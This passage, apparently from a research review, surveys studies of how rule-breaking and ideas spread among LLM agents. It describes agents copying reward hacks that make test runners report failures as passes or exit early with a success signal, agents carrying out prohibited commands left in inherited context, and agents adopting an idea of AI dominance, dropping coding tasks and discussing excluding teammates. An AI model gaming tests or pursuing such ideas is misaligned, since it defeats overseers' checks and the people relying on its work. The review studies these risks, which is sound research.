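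The early figures show that cheating had several starting points. Each network had 191 agents that the experimenter had not planted, and the 11% that cheated come to about 21. Only about six agents could see the planted cheater's code. Even if all six copied it, about 15 others must have started on their own or copied an agent that had.

The planted records leave little doubt that an agent can copy a neighbor's cheat, so copying probably caused some of the growth. A cleaner test within the networks would compare the planted cheater's neighbors with the neighbors of a planted honest agent in the first round after the cheat.

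On the second problem, all 3,055 agent sessions followed the rule, although these networks also had a planted cheater. The evidence for spread through a network therefore comes from a single programming problem, and whether cheating could spread at all depended on the problem. Vaid also compared randomly wired networks with networks in which an agent's neighbors were linked to one another. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the others, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

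### Tricks that work on any task

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with agents that had learned during training to cheat. They first trained small open models on invented documents about how programming tests work. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, to reward the models for passing tests that were easy to fool.

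Two of the resulting models served as seed agents. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a configuration file (conftest) that made the testing program report failures as passes. The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, usually ended the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Either trick works on almost any task, unlike a cheat written for one faulty test.

Agents running on 14 other models then saw 3, 5 or 10 of a seed agent's submissions, all from other tasks or earlier rounds, and wrote code for a new problem. The problems were hard but had correct tests, so honest code could pass. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the easily exploited tests and failed a stricter check on which the tricks did not work. They read 400 of the submissions counted as hacks and agreed that all of them were hacks. The table shows how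 often some of the models produced a hack on the first attempt.

| Model that saw the code | 3 submissions, report trick | 10 submissions, report trick | 10 submissions, exit trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

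When the seed agents had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, almost no hacks followed. This control shows that the seeds' hacks caused the others. The configuration file may have spread better because it looks like an ordinary test file, whereas a bare exit command has no obvious purpose in a solution.

The ranking of models is nearly the reverse of Vaid's, in which OpenAI's models copied and Claude did not. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different versions, and versions can differ. Claude Opus 5, for example, copied much less than Opus 4.7. The tasks also differ. Hu and colleagues don't count a model as hacking if it solves the problem honestly, even if it also includes the trick, so a low score can reflect skill as much as restraint.

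GPT-5.5 almost never used the report trick in the original comparison, but it did so in 15% to 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it received the error messages. A model can also score low because it doesn't understand the trick, which probably explains some of the near-zero rates among the smaller models. Inability doesn't explain Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's experiments, since it identified the faulty test every time.

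### Hacks that outlive their source

Hu and colleagues also tested whether hacks passed from one agent to the next, which the radicalization experiment had not done. An ordinary agent read the seed's code and wrote its own. Each later agent in the chain, also ordinary and on the same model, read only the previous agent's output. On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the hacks. On problems that a model usually failed, hacks persisted in several chains among agents that had not seen the seed's code, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains the exit trick became more common.

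Hu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let *x* be the share of hacks among the passing submissions at one step, and suppose it is small. An agent that reads *k* of them has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one hack. If it sees one, it produces a hack with probability $\theta_1$. If it sees none, it solves the problem honestly with probability $u_0$. The next share of hacks among passing submissions is therefore about

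$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

Hacks spread if the fraction in front of *x* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent reads five submissions and, if exactly one is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If the problems are easy enough that agents can solve 80% of them honestly, the fraction is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and hacks die out. With the same copying rate on harder problems, of which agents can solve only 20% honestly, the fraction is 2.5 and hacks take over.

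This fraction corresponds to $R_0$ in the epidemic models. The calculation assumes that agents hack only after seeing a hack, which would be wrong for Vaid's teams, where many agents hacked without having seen one.

The exit trick also changed as it passed along the chain. In Gemini's chains, more and more of the hacks came with comments justifying them, and the comments were rated as increasingly persuasive. Hu and colleagues then used an agent from the sixth step of such a chain as a new seed. After a failed first attempt, agents on Qwen3-235B adopted its trick in 65% to 83% of cases, compared with 9% to 16% for the original seed. The justifications are a plausible reason for the increase, but the two seeds' code may have differed in other ways.

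The agents trained to cheat could also pass on their tricks when they only wrote plans and no code. With the Qwen-based planner, agents built on all 13 models tested produced some hacks, while a clean planner led to almost none. The agents following the plans were partly doing what they had been told, so this is weaker evidence that agents pick up habits from each other.

Hacks seem to spread most when successful honest work is scarce. When a clean agent combined the submissions of a seed and three honest agents, the hack almost never survived if an honest submission had also passed. If none had, models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often included the hack in the final version.

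### Hearing what happened to others

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. The agent had to recommend a supplier of printer toner, and an environmental regulation covered large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Depending on the model, agents chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, averaged over several wordings of the rule and sizes of fine.

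In some conditions, the prompt included news about a peer. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small and unlikely, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. This imbalance may arise partly because compliance already at 8% can hardly fall further.

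The experimenters wrote all of this news into the prompt rather than having agents pass it on, so the study shows how agents might respond to such a message but not that rule-breaking spreads from one agent to another. A fine is also information about enforcement, so an agent that complies after hearing of one may simply expect a greater penalty for breaking the rules, rather than be following another agent's example.

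The strongest pressure was an employee's urgent deadline, which cut every model's compliance to 9% or less under the same weak rule. Claims that other people ignored the rule, or got away with it, had only moderate effects. If a whole team of agents starts breaking a rule in the same hour, a shared deadline is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as a peer's bad example.

### Onset, spread and recovery

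Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tried to fit such findings into one model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish three processes:

- **Onset** (which they call accidental mutation) is when an agent starts pursuing a prohibited course of action without having received one from elsewhere.
- **Spread** requires both that unsafe material reaches another agent and that this agent acts on it or passes it on.
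- **Recovery** is when an affected agent recognizes the problem and stops. The model also counts agents that someone has isolated or reset as recovered.

All three are changes to a session's context, and the model's weights stay the same. Even rare failures can matter in a large population. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent decisions is 63%. Whether the behavior can then spread depends on $R_0=dq$, where *d* is the number of other sessions that an affected session reaches before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the behavior. With three contacts and a 40% chance, $R_0$ is 1.2, which is above 1, so the behavior can spread.

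Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios, including refunds, medical privacy and software releases, to estimate how readily agents take up prohibited behavior. Each agent faced a scenario as an ordinary task, as a direct request to do something prohibited, and as unfinished work. In the unfinished version, another model with weakened safeguards had already inspected the situation and written out the prohibited command. The new agent received this history and the word "Continue". A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out a prohibited action.

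| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents in the last column had also received a harmful goal, which may explain part of the large difference between the first and last columns. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of presenting that goal as work in progress, which is an increase of 5 to 45 points. Each model went through each scenario only once. On the researchers' own test, the increase was clearly larger than chance would produce only for DeepSeek and the larger GLM model. Finding 0 cases in 20 doesn't show that onset is rare, because the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

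Wu and colleagues did not measure the other quantities in their model, such as how often onset occurs naturally, how many sessions an affected agent reaches, and how quickly it recovers. They found that one widely used setup let supposedly separate test runs exchange files over a network, so a route for spread can exist where nobody intended one. But no agent in the study found that route by itself or passed on unsafe work.

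A further experiment suggests that the agents were mostly finishing a command that was ready to run. Wu and colleagues cut the inherited history short at about 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. DeepSeek's rate of prohibited actions fell to zero, from 85% with the complete history, but it didn't recover either, since every run with a shortened history timed out or ended without a resolution. The smaller GLM model did something prohibited in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history still contained a complete command, and in none of the 38 where the history broke off in the middle of reasoning or text.

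## Experiments on opinions, selfish play and self-spreading ideas

Agents have a practical reason to copy a cheat that gets them past a test, but they gain nothing by agreeing with one another about immigration, or about cats and dogs. Experiments on opinions can therefore show whether agents follow one another without such a reason. They often do, and a group can even settle on a view it would have rejected if it had started out evenly divided.

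### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of the same model in a group and gave each copy one of two opinions. At each step, their program picked one agent at random and showed it the opinions of the other 49, in random order and under meaningless names. The agent had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It saw no arguments, remembered nothing from earlier steps and did not see its own previous choice. A change of opinion in this experiment therefore means that the model answered the same question differently when given a different list.

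The balance of opinion in the group is

$$m=\frac{N_A-N_B}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents in the group, $N_A$ is the number who support opinion A, and $N_B$ is the number who support opinion B. The balance is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly divided.

In one test, groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, the groups always moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological classification, some groups ended up agreeing on that instead, and when 90% started with it, nearly all groups did. The experimenters changed only the starting balance, so the difference must come from what the agents saw of each other's choices.

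De Marzo and colleagues call this outcome "collective misalignment". The term means that a group went against the view it chooses when it starts evenly split. It doesn't imply that either view is right. The effect depends on the topic and the model. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B always moved to self-identification.

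To explain these differences, the researchers measured how often an agent chose A for each balance *m*. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$P(A)=\tfrac12\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\}$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favors A.

Suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, because of its leaning. If only 10% of the others support A, it chooses A just 8% of the time. The group as a whole comes to rest where

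$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

With these values, a group can settle with about 99% of agents on A or about 94% on B. The tipping point is just over 71% support for B. A group that starts below this will usually end up on A, and one that starts above it will usually end up on B and stay there, even though every member leans towards A.

The second resting place exists only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

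$$|h|<\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If the leaning is stronger than that, the group returns to A wherever it starts. Physicists use the same equations for magnets, which can stay magnetized against a weak outside field.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leans against. The formula correctly predicted which groups would stay with that opinion and which would return to the one the model favors.

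A group can also tip if somebody adds stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. In the worked example, about 20 stubborn supporters of B would be enough to tip 50 agents that all start on A, and the group would stay on B after those supporters left. In the experiment, 35 stubborn agents caused a lasting change in 50 Gemma agents on the question of gender, but on renewable energy even 225 had no lasting effect. Someone who investigates a group's change of opinion may therefore find that the agents that caused it have gone.

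The percentages depend partly on the wording of the prompt. All five versions produced the S-shaped curve, but some pairs of opinions were above the limit with one version and below it with another. The agents also had only the list and their training to base their choices on. An agent that remembers its earlier choice and the reasons for it might be harder to sway.

### How group size changes the outcome

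In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent can see how common each choice is across the group. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its own and its partners' words from its last five rounds.

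With two words and five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the game. This let them study groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, a communications officer at one of the universities involved. Smaller runs with the actual models gave very similar results.

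The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words and compared each group's final choice with what an agent picks before interacting with others. Some groups amplified a preference that the agents already had, and others developed a preference when the individual agents had none. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Groups could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

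In a small group, a few lucky early matches can fill everyone's memory with the same word. In a large group, the luck averages out, and the result depends on how the model typically responds to a mixed history. A model with no preference when its memory is empty may still favor one word after a few mismatches, and testing a single new agent can't reveal that preference.

Restarting a platform several times is not always enough to tell a model's own tendency from copying, because a large group can reach the same outcome every time through interaction alone. On the pair "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual preferences, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his". An evaluator who saw only the groups would conclude that the individual agents had different preferences. Also testing each agent alone would prevent that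 mistake.

The naming game is weaker evidence that agents conform of their own accord, because the game rewards them for matching. Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

### Selfish play or self-defense?

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents play games in which each could cooperate with or defect against each of the others. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers also used two related games, chicken and stag hunt. Each game had five rounds, and the players exchanged short messages before every decision.

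The study followed a "default" player, whose instructions described it as a competitive game player and little more. In the uniform version, all three players had these instructions. In the mixed version, one opponent had instructions to value cooperation and honesty, and the other to win by any means, including deception.

Chang and colleagues use "misalignment contagion" to mean a drift towards antisocial behavior, but they measured it with questionnaires rather than by how often the default player defected. Before and after each game, the player answered yes or no to statements that indicate traits such as agreeableness or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The score for a trait is the share of answers that match it. The table shows the change in score over the game, in percentage points.

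| Model | Agreeableness, uniform | Agreeableness, mixed | Machiavellianism, uniform | Machiavellianism, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Two of the four models gave more antisocial answers after playing, and the other two hardly did. In Llama and DeepSeek, some of the drift also appeared when no player had malicious instructions. A competitive game may be enough to produce this drift, which would make it an effect of shared context. But players without malicious instructions can still betray one another, so these games don't rule out influence between players.

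The difference between the two versions is better evidence. It shows that the opponents' instructions changed the default player's answers, by as much as 30 points for Machiavellianism in Llama. The difference may understate the malicious player's effect, because the mixed version also added a benevolent player.

But an agent that has just lost points to a liar has good reason to become less trusting. In one published game, a Llama player cooperated with both opponents in the first round, and one of them defected. In the next round, the Llama player defected against that opponent and kept cooperating with the other. This looks like self-defense, since a player that had picked up selfishness from the malicious player would have had no reason to keep cooperating with the other opponent.

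One excerpt isn't conclusive, and some of the questionnaire results point the other way. After mixed games, Llama agreed 31 points more often with statements that the end justifies the means, which goes beyond caution towards one cheat. But it had a record of betrayals in its context when it answered, and we don't know whether the change would last without that record.

Players chose separately for each opponent, so their decisions could help show whether selfishness spreads. If it does, default players should defect more often against the benevolent player after meeting a malicious one. Another test would be to let an agent watch one player exploit another without losing any points itself. The study shows that some models' answers depend on how others treat them, but not that selfishness passes from one agent to the next.

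### Ideas built to spread

The agents in these experiments influenced others without trying to make them pass anything on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead whoever adopts them to try to convert others. This is close to the chain missing from the radicalization experiment.

In their main test, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers wrote an idea into one agent's instructions and let that agent only send messages. A language model had rewritten these instructions over about nine generations, with the researchers keeping the versions that spread best. The results therefore show what a message selected for its ability to spread can do, but give little evidence of how often such ideas arise by themselves.

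Each of the other agents had a private memory file. At the end, a message warned them that their context was about to be wiped and told them to save what was important to them. A language model then graded each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the idea, counted as adoption. This is a strict measure, since an agent that politely discussed the idea and returned to its code would not count.

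The four ideas were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over humans. The two benign ideas generally spread more easily. Concern for AI welfare spread in all the models compared except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write it to memory. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

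Adopting an idea sometimes changed what the agents did. In teams running Gemini 3 Flash, some agents dropped their coding tasks to work toward AI dominance, and agents often discussed converting or excluding teammates that had not joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

In this layout the seed agent could write to everyone, so its own persistent messages may have caused most of the adoption. The researchers also tried a layout in which it could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest. Adoption was much lower, mostly because the idea often failed to spread beyond that teammate.

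The researchers studied longer chains in a separate experiment. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the researchers wiped their contexts and left only their files. Agents whose files now contained something likely to be passed on then met new partners, for up to ten steps. Ideas taken from the team experiment often did not survive the chain intact, so the researchers bred new ones.

Many of these ideas also changed as they spread. A claim about the greatness of American technology turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on their operating system. A call for AI rights lost its political content and became a custom of taking the next agent seriously. Some of the change came from agents retelling the idea in their own words, and some from agents mixing it with their default instructions. The share of agents that passed something on did not fall as the original idea faded. The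 ideas that survived best came with instructions to copy the text word for word.

How well a message spread depended heavily on where an agent stored it. In tests with messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action and pass the request on, agents that had saved the message in a file that becomes part of their standing instructions infected 55% of the partners they met. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, usually failing because they never brought it up. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if each meeting transmits an idea with probability *p*, the idea can keep growing only if an agent meets more than 1/*p* others. This threshold is about two partners at the higher rate and six at the lower one.

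The seed agent almost certainly caused the whale advocacy in the team's memory files, since coding agents would be very unlikely to write it by chance. Its influence on concern for AI welfare is less clear, because a model that has just read that its context will be wiped may write about its own continuity even if nobody has mentioned the subject. Running a team with the same final warning but no seed agent would show how often that happens.

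Style is also an unreliable sign of transmission. The bred messages were full of references to consciousness, signals and "resonance", but the language of resonance was more common in new messages that a model wrote without any selection (29%) than in the bred ones (22%). Most other models the researchers tried had similar habits. Two agents that start writing this way may therefore have both learned the habit in training, rather than picked it up from another agent. However, removing these themes did make the harmful ideas spread less well on average.

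### Simple and complex contagion

One persistent agent was enough to spread some of these ideas, whereas the agents in the opinion experiments responded to how many others agreed. Spread from a single agent resembles simple contagion, in which each exposure has an independent chance of causing adoption. Each further exposure therefore adds less to the total probability than the one before. If the chance per exposure is 20%, the probability of adoption is 20% after one exposure, 36% after two and 49% after three.

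In complex contagion, early exposures have little effect on their own, and adoption rises steeply once enough contacts agree. The S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues found fits this pattern. In the worked example, an agent becomes only 4 percentage points more likely to choose A when support for A rises from 0 to 10% of the group, but 19 points more likely when support rises from 30 to 40%.

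The distinction matters because simple and complex contagion spread best on different networks. In a clustered network, an agent's contacts are often linked to each other. When two neighboring agents adopt an idea, they are likely to have a contact in common, which then hears it from both. Random links carry the idea to distant parts of the network, but usually to agents that hear it from only one source. Random links therefore help simple contagion and hold back complex contagion.

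In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested how peers' opinions affect agents built on two small models. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve as the number of accepting peers increased. For Mistral 7B, it reached 50% at about two peers for a plausible temperature, five for a doubtful one and ten for an implausible one.

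The source of a claim also mattered. To accept a plausible claim, Qwen2.5-3B needed support from three peers described as experts, or from more than nine described as unreliable. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, 2026) also found that appeals to credibility or logic can sway an agent's judgment, depending on the context. Banerjee and Moghaddas explain their results by how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. For instance, an agent that had read about a heat wave needed more persuasion to accept that the temperature was mild.

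They then placed 30 agents on networks with the same average number of links and gave a few of them the belief. With Qwen agents, the belief reached an average of 67% of the group on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral agents, the figures were 83% and 65%. When Qwen agents were given a claim about commuting times instead, they were 62% and 48%. All the agents in each comparison had the same model and instructions, so their own leanings can't explain the difference between networks.

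This holds only for claims near the boundary between spreading everywhere and dying out. A very plausible claim spreads throughout both kinds of network, and a very implausible one dies out in both. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite a 2025 study by Wan, Riedl and Lazer, which found that clustering helps only if adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it.

The complex contagion may also come partly from the instructions. The standard prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accept it, which is close to describing a threshold. Agents with a credulous personality adopted even implausible claims after one peer did, while skeptical agents never adopted them. The same model can therefore show simple contagion, complex contagion or none, depending on its instructions.

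Elsewhere the findings are mixed. Durupinar's panic curve fitted simple contagion, and in Vaid's experiments a single accepted cheat produced most of the copying and clustered networks showed no advantage. I suspect the results differ because the exposures contain different information. An agent that sees a working cheat can confirm it by running the tests, so it has little need of a second example, whereas an agent that can't check tomorrow's temperature must rely on the number and quality of its sources. If so, whether agents need several exposures depends on what is spreading, and researchers will have to study tricks, alarms and beliefs separately.

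### Which designs separate influence from shared leanings

The opinion experiment by De Marzo and colleagues isolates the effect of peers best. They asked the same model the same question and changed only the list of peers' choices, so the results give separate estimates of how strongly the model follows the majority and how much it favors an answer on its own. In their basic test, Banerjee and Moghaddas also changed only one thing, the number of peers, but their agents were instructed to take account of peers, so the size of the effect is hard to generalize.

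The naming game shows that a group's choice can differ from its members' initial preferences. It doesn't cleanly separate influence from the agents' own leanings, because some of those leanings appear only when an agent has a history to respond to. In the three-player games, only the difference between the uniform and mixed versions reflects the change of opponents, and that difference may come more from self-defense than from contagion. For the self-spreading ideas, the evidence of influence is strong when agents would rarely raise the idea themselves.

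De Marzo and colleagues compared the leanings of their nine models across all the opinion pairs and found that most tended to favor the same side. Using models from different companies would therefore not remove the problem of shared leanings, because two agents may still agree without either having influenced the other.

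## Sentiment among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook holds the largest public record of agents writing to one another, but no experimenter controls what they read there. Three studies of its first months seem to contradict each other, mostly because they compared different things. One found that hostility is contagious, another that replies neutralize negativity, and a third that agents hardly influence one another.

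### The accounts and the people behind them

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Every few hours, OpenClaw prompts the agent to browse the site and decide whether to write anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts by October 6. Activity peaked in the first weeks and has slowly declined since.

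Outsiders can read what agents post on Moltbook, but they can't see which accounts have the same owner. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Two accounts that complain in the same words may therefore have the same owner and the same instructions.

Outsiders also can't be sure that an agent wrote a given post, because anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from timing, since an agent that wakes on a schedule should post at more regular intervals than one prompted by a person. For each of 9,838 accounts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people.

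The second figure is probably too high. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts one time in ten, at random, will have a ratio of about √(1 − 0.1), or 0.95, even if nobody intervenes. If it posts more in some weeks than in others, the ratio can easily exceed 1. Li also found that irregular accounts were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents back in. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts.

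A few accounts can also dominate the statistics. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the two weeks that Li studied. In the longer record, about half of all the comments collected were on fewer than 1% of posts, which bots had flooded.

### Do replies neutralize negativity?

Ben Chaabane and colleagues studied Moltbook activity up to May 6. They used a small language model trained on tweets to label each text as negative, neutral or positive. Only 8% of posts were negative, but these received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones.

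That ratio depends on which comments and posts the data include. The data came from a public archive that Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*. Its April release includes comments for only 24% of the posts that had received any. Feng and colleagues found that 57% of posts in the site's first month were standard commands for creating a digital token, which give other agents little to discuss. If half of the neutral posts were commands that nobody answered, the other half would average 0.86 comments, and the ratio would fall to 1.8. But positive posts, which are unlikely to be token commands, received even fewer comments than neutral ones, so negative posts probably do attract more attention.

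The table shows how agents replied to each kind of content. For the last column, Ben chaabane and colleagues paired the same replies with random parents (a parent is the post or comment that a reply answers).

| Reply | To negative content | To neutral content | To positive content | To negative content, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 17.4% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| Neutral | 53.4% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
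| Positive | 17.0% | 27.0% | 45.1% | 26.5% |

They concluded that agents tend to neutralize negativity, because neutral replies to negative content were much more common than negative ones. The random pairs contradict this, because 53.8% of their replies are neutral, slightly more than in the real pairs. Agents write neutral comments about half the time, and no more often when the parent is negative.

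When the parent is negative, negative replies are ten percentage points more common in real parent-reply pairs than in random pairs, and positive replies are about ten points less common. Replies therefore resemble their parents in sentiment more than chance would predict. The resemblance is even stronger for positive content, which gets positive replies 45% of the time, compared with 27% for comments in general.

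Ben Chaabane and colleagues also report that 61% of later replies in a thread are neutral, compared with 53% of first replies. This increase came from a drop in positive replies, from 28% to 19%, while the negative share stayed at about 20%.

Their evidence that the whole site recovers from bad days is weak too. They took the 10% of days with the lowest average sentiment in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sentiment averaged −0.079 on those days and −0.071 three days later, compared with 0.011 over the whole period, so it had made up less than a tenth of the gap. Even this small rise could have happened without any dampening, because days chosen for being unusually low tend to be followed by higher ones. The researchers also call for caution, since the worst day came near the end of their data.

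Their claim that negativity doesn't build up along a thread is better supported. If each reply depended only on the message it answers, with the probabilities in the table, the reply to a reply would be negative 20% of the time after a negative post and 16% after a positive one. So even if contagion caused all of the resemblance, little of it would remain after two steps. Few threads get that far, since 87% of the comments were first replies.

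### Three explanations for the ten-point excess

Contagion could explain the excess of negative replies. An agent that reads a gloomy post may write a gloomier reply than it would have written to a cheerful one.

It could also come from the subject. If a post reports that someone has stolen an agent's passwords, a helpful reply will probably mention theft and damage too, and a classifier may label both texts negative. The post affected the reply by setting its subject, but the reply might have been the same if the post had been calm. The Facebook experiment had a similar difficulty, because the posts it hid contained news as well as feelings.

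The third possibility is that some accounts are habitually negative and mostly reply to negative content. Suppose these accounts write negative comments 80% of the time and all others do so 15% of the time, whatever they are replying to. If the habitually negative accounts wrote 23% of the replies to negative content but only 7% of all replies, about 30% of replies to negative content and 20% of all replies would be negative, as on Moltbook, without any agent having influenced another.

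According to Gautam and colleagues, about 15% of the comments in the archive are by agents on their own posts. An agent's post and its comment will often share a subject and a tone, but that resemblance can't be influence between agents. If 60% of agents' replies to their own negative posts were negative, the rate among all other replies to negative content would be only about 25%, and half of the excess would be gone.

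Ben chaabane and colleagues partly tested the role of individual accounts by removing the most active 10% of agents. The share of negative replies to negative content then fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. This shows that busy accounts matter, but not how much of the excess over random pairs they explain, because the study doesn't report a new random-pair rate for the remaining agents. The original rate of 19.7% includes the active agents' comments, so it would fall without them if they were unusually negative. The remaining excess would be 3.8 points if the random-pair rate stayed at 19.7%, but 8.5 points if it fell to 15%.

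Neutral replies to negative content still outnumbered negative ones after chronically negative agents were removed. This doesn't separate the explanations either, because removing agents for writing negative comments will reduce negative comments whether or not those agents were reacting to what they read.

### Shuffles that could tell them apart

The original shuffle broke every connection between a reply and its parent, including subject, author and tone. A shuffle that preserves one of these connections can show how much of the resemblance that connection explains.

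Researchers could test whether the subject explains the excess resemblance by swapping parents only among replies on the same subject. A reply to a negative post about stolen passwords might then be paired with a neutral post about stolen passwords. If the subject explains the excess, replies should resemble their new parents as much as their real ones.

To test for habitually negative accounts, researchers could instead swap parents only among replies by the same agent. An agent that complains whatever it reads will look the same after this shuffle. For each explanation, the table shows whether the real pairs should still contain more negative replies than the shuffled ones if that explanation alone were true.

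| Sole cause of the excess | Shuffle within a subject | Shuffle within an agent | Shuffle within both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subject | No | Yes | No |
| Habitually negative accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Contagion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first shuffle needs a good way to group posts by subject. Gautam and colleagues found 60% of posts in a single community called "general", so Moltbook's communities are a poor guide to subject. Software can group posts by their wording instead, but it may put complaints together even when their subjects differ. Shuffling within such a group would hide real contagion, because it would mostly replace negative parents with other negative parents.

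For the second shuffle, an agent's own earlier comments are the best guide to its usual tone. In *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, Hasan and Shahid (2026) also try to separate an agent's habitual emotion from its reaction to a post, but they infer the habit from the account's biography. The biography is a poor substitute for earlier comments, since only 11% of the comments Feng and colleagues studied clearly matched the agent's description of itself.

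The most informative test would be to shuffle replies written by the same agent on the same subject. This requires agents that have written several replies on one subject. These are mostly busy accounts, which are the most likely to be spam bots. Researchers would first have to remove repeated comments and agents' replies to themselves.

An excess that remained after all of this would be good evidence of contagion, but not proof. Agents choose which posts to answer, and an agent whose owner has just told it to warn others about scams may look for alarming posts and write alarming replies. The owner's instruction would then be a hidden cause of both, which is the kind of problem Shalizi and Thomas warned about.

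### What the labels and daily averages miss

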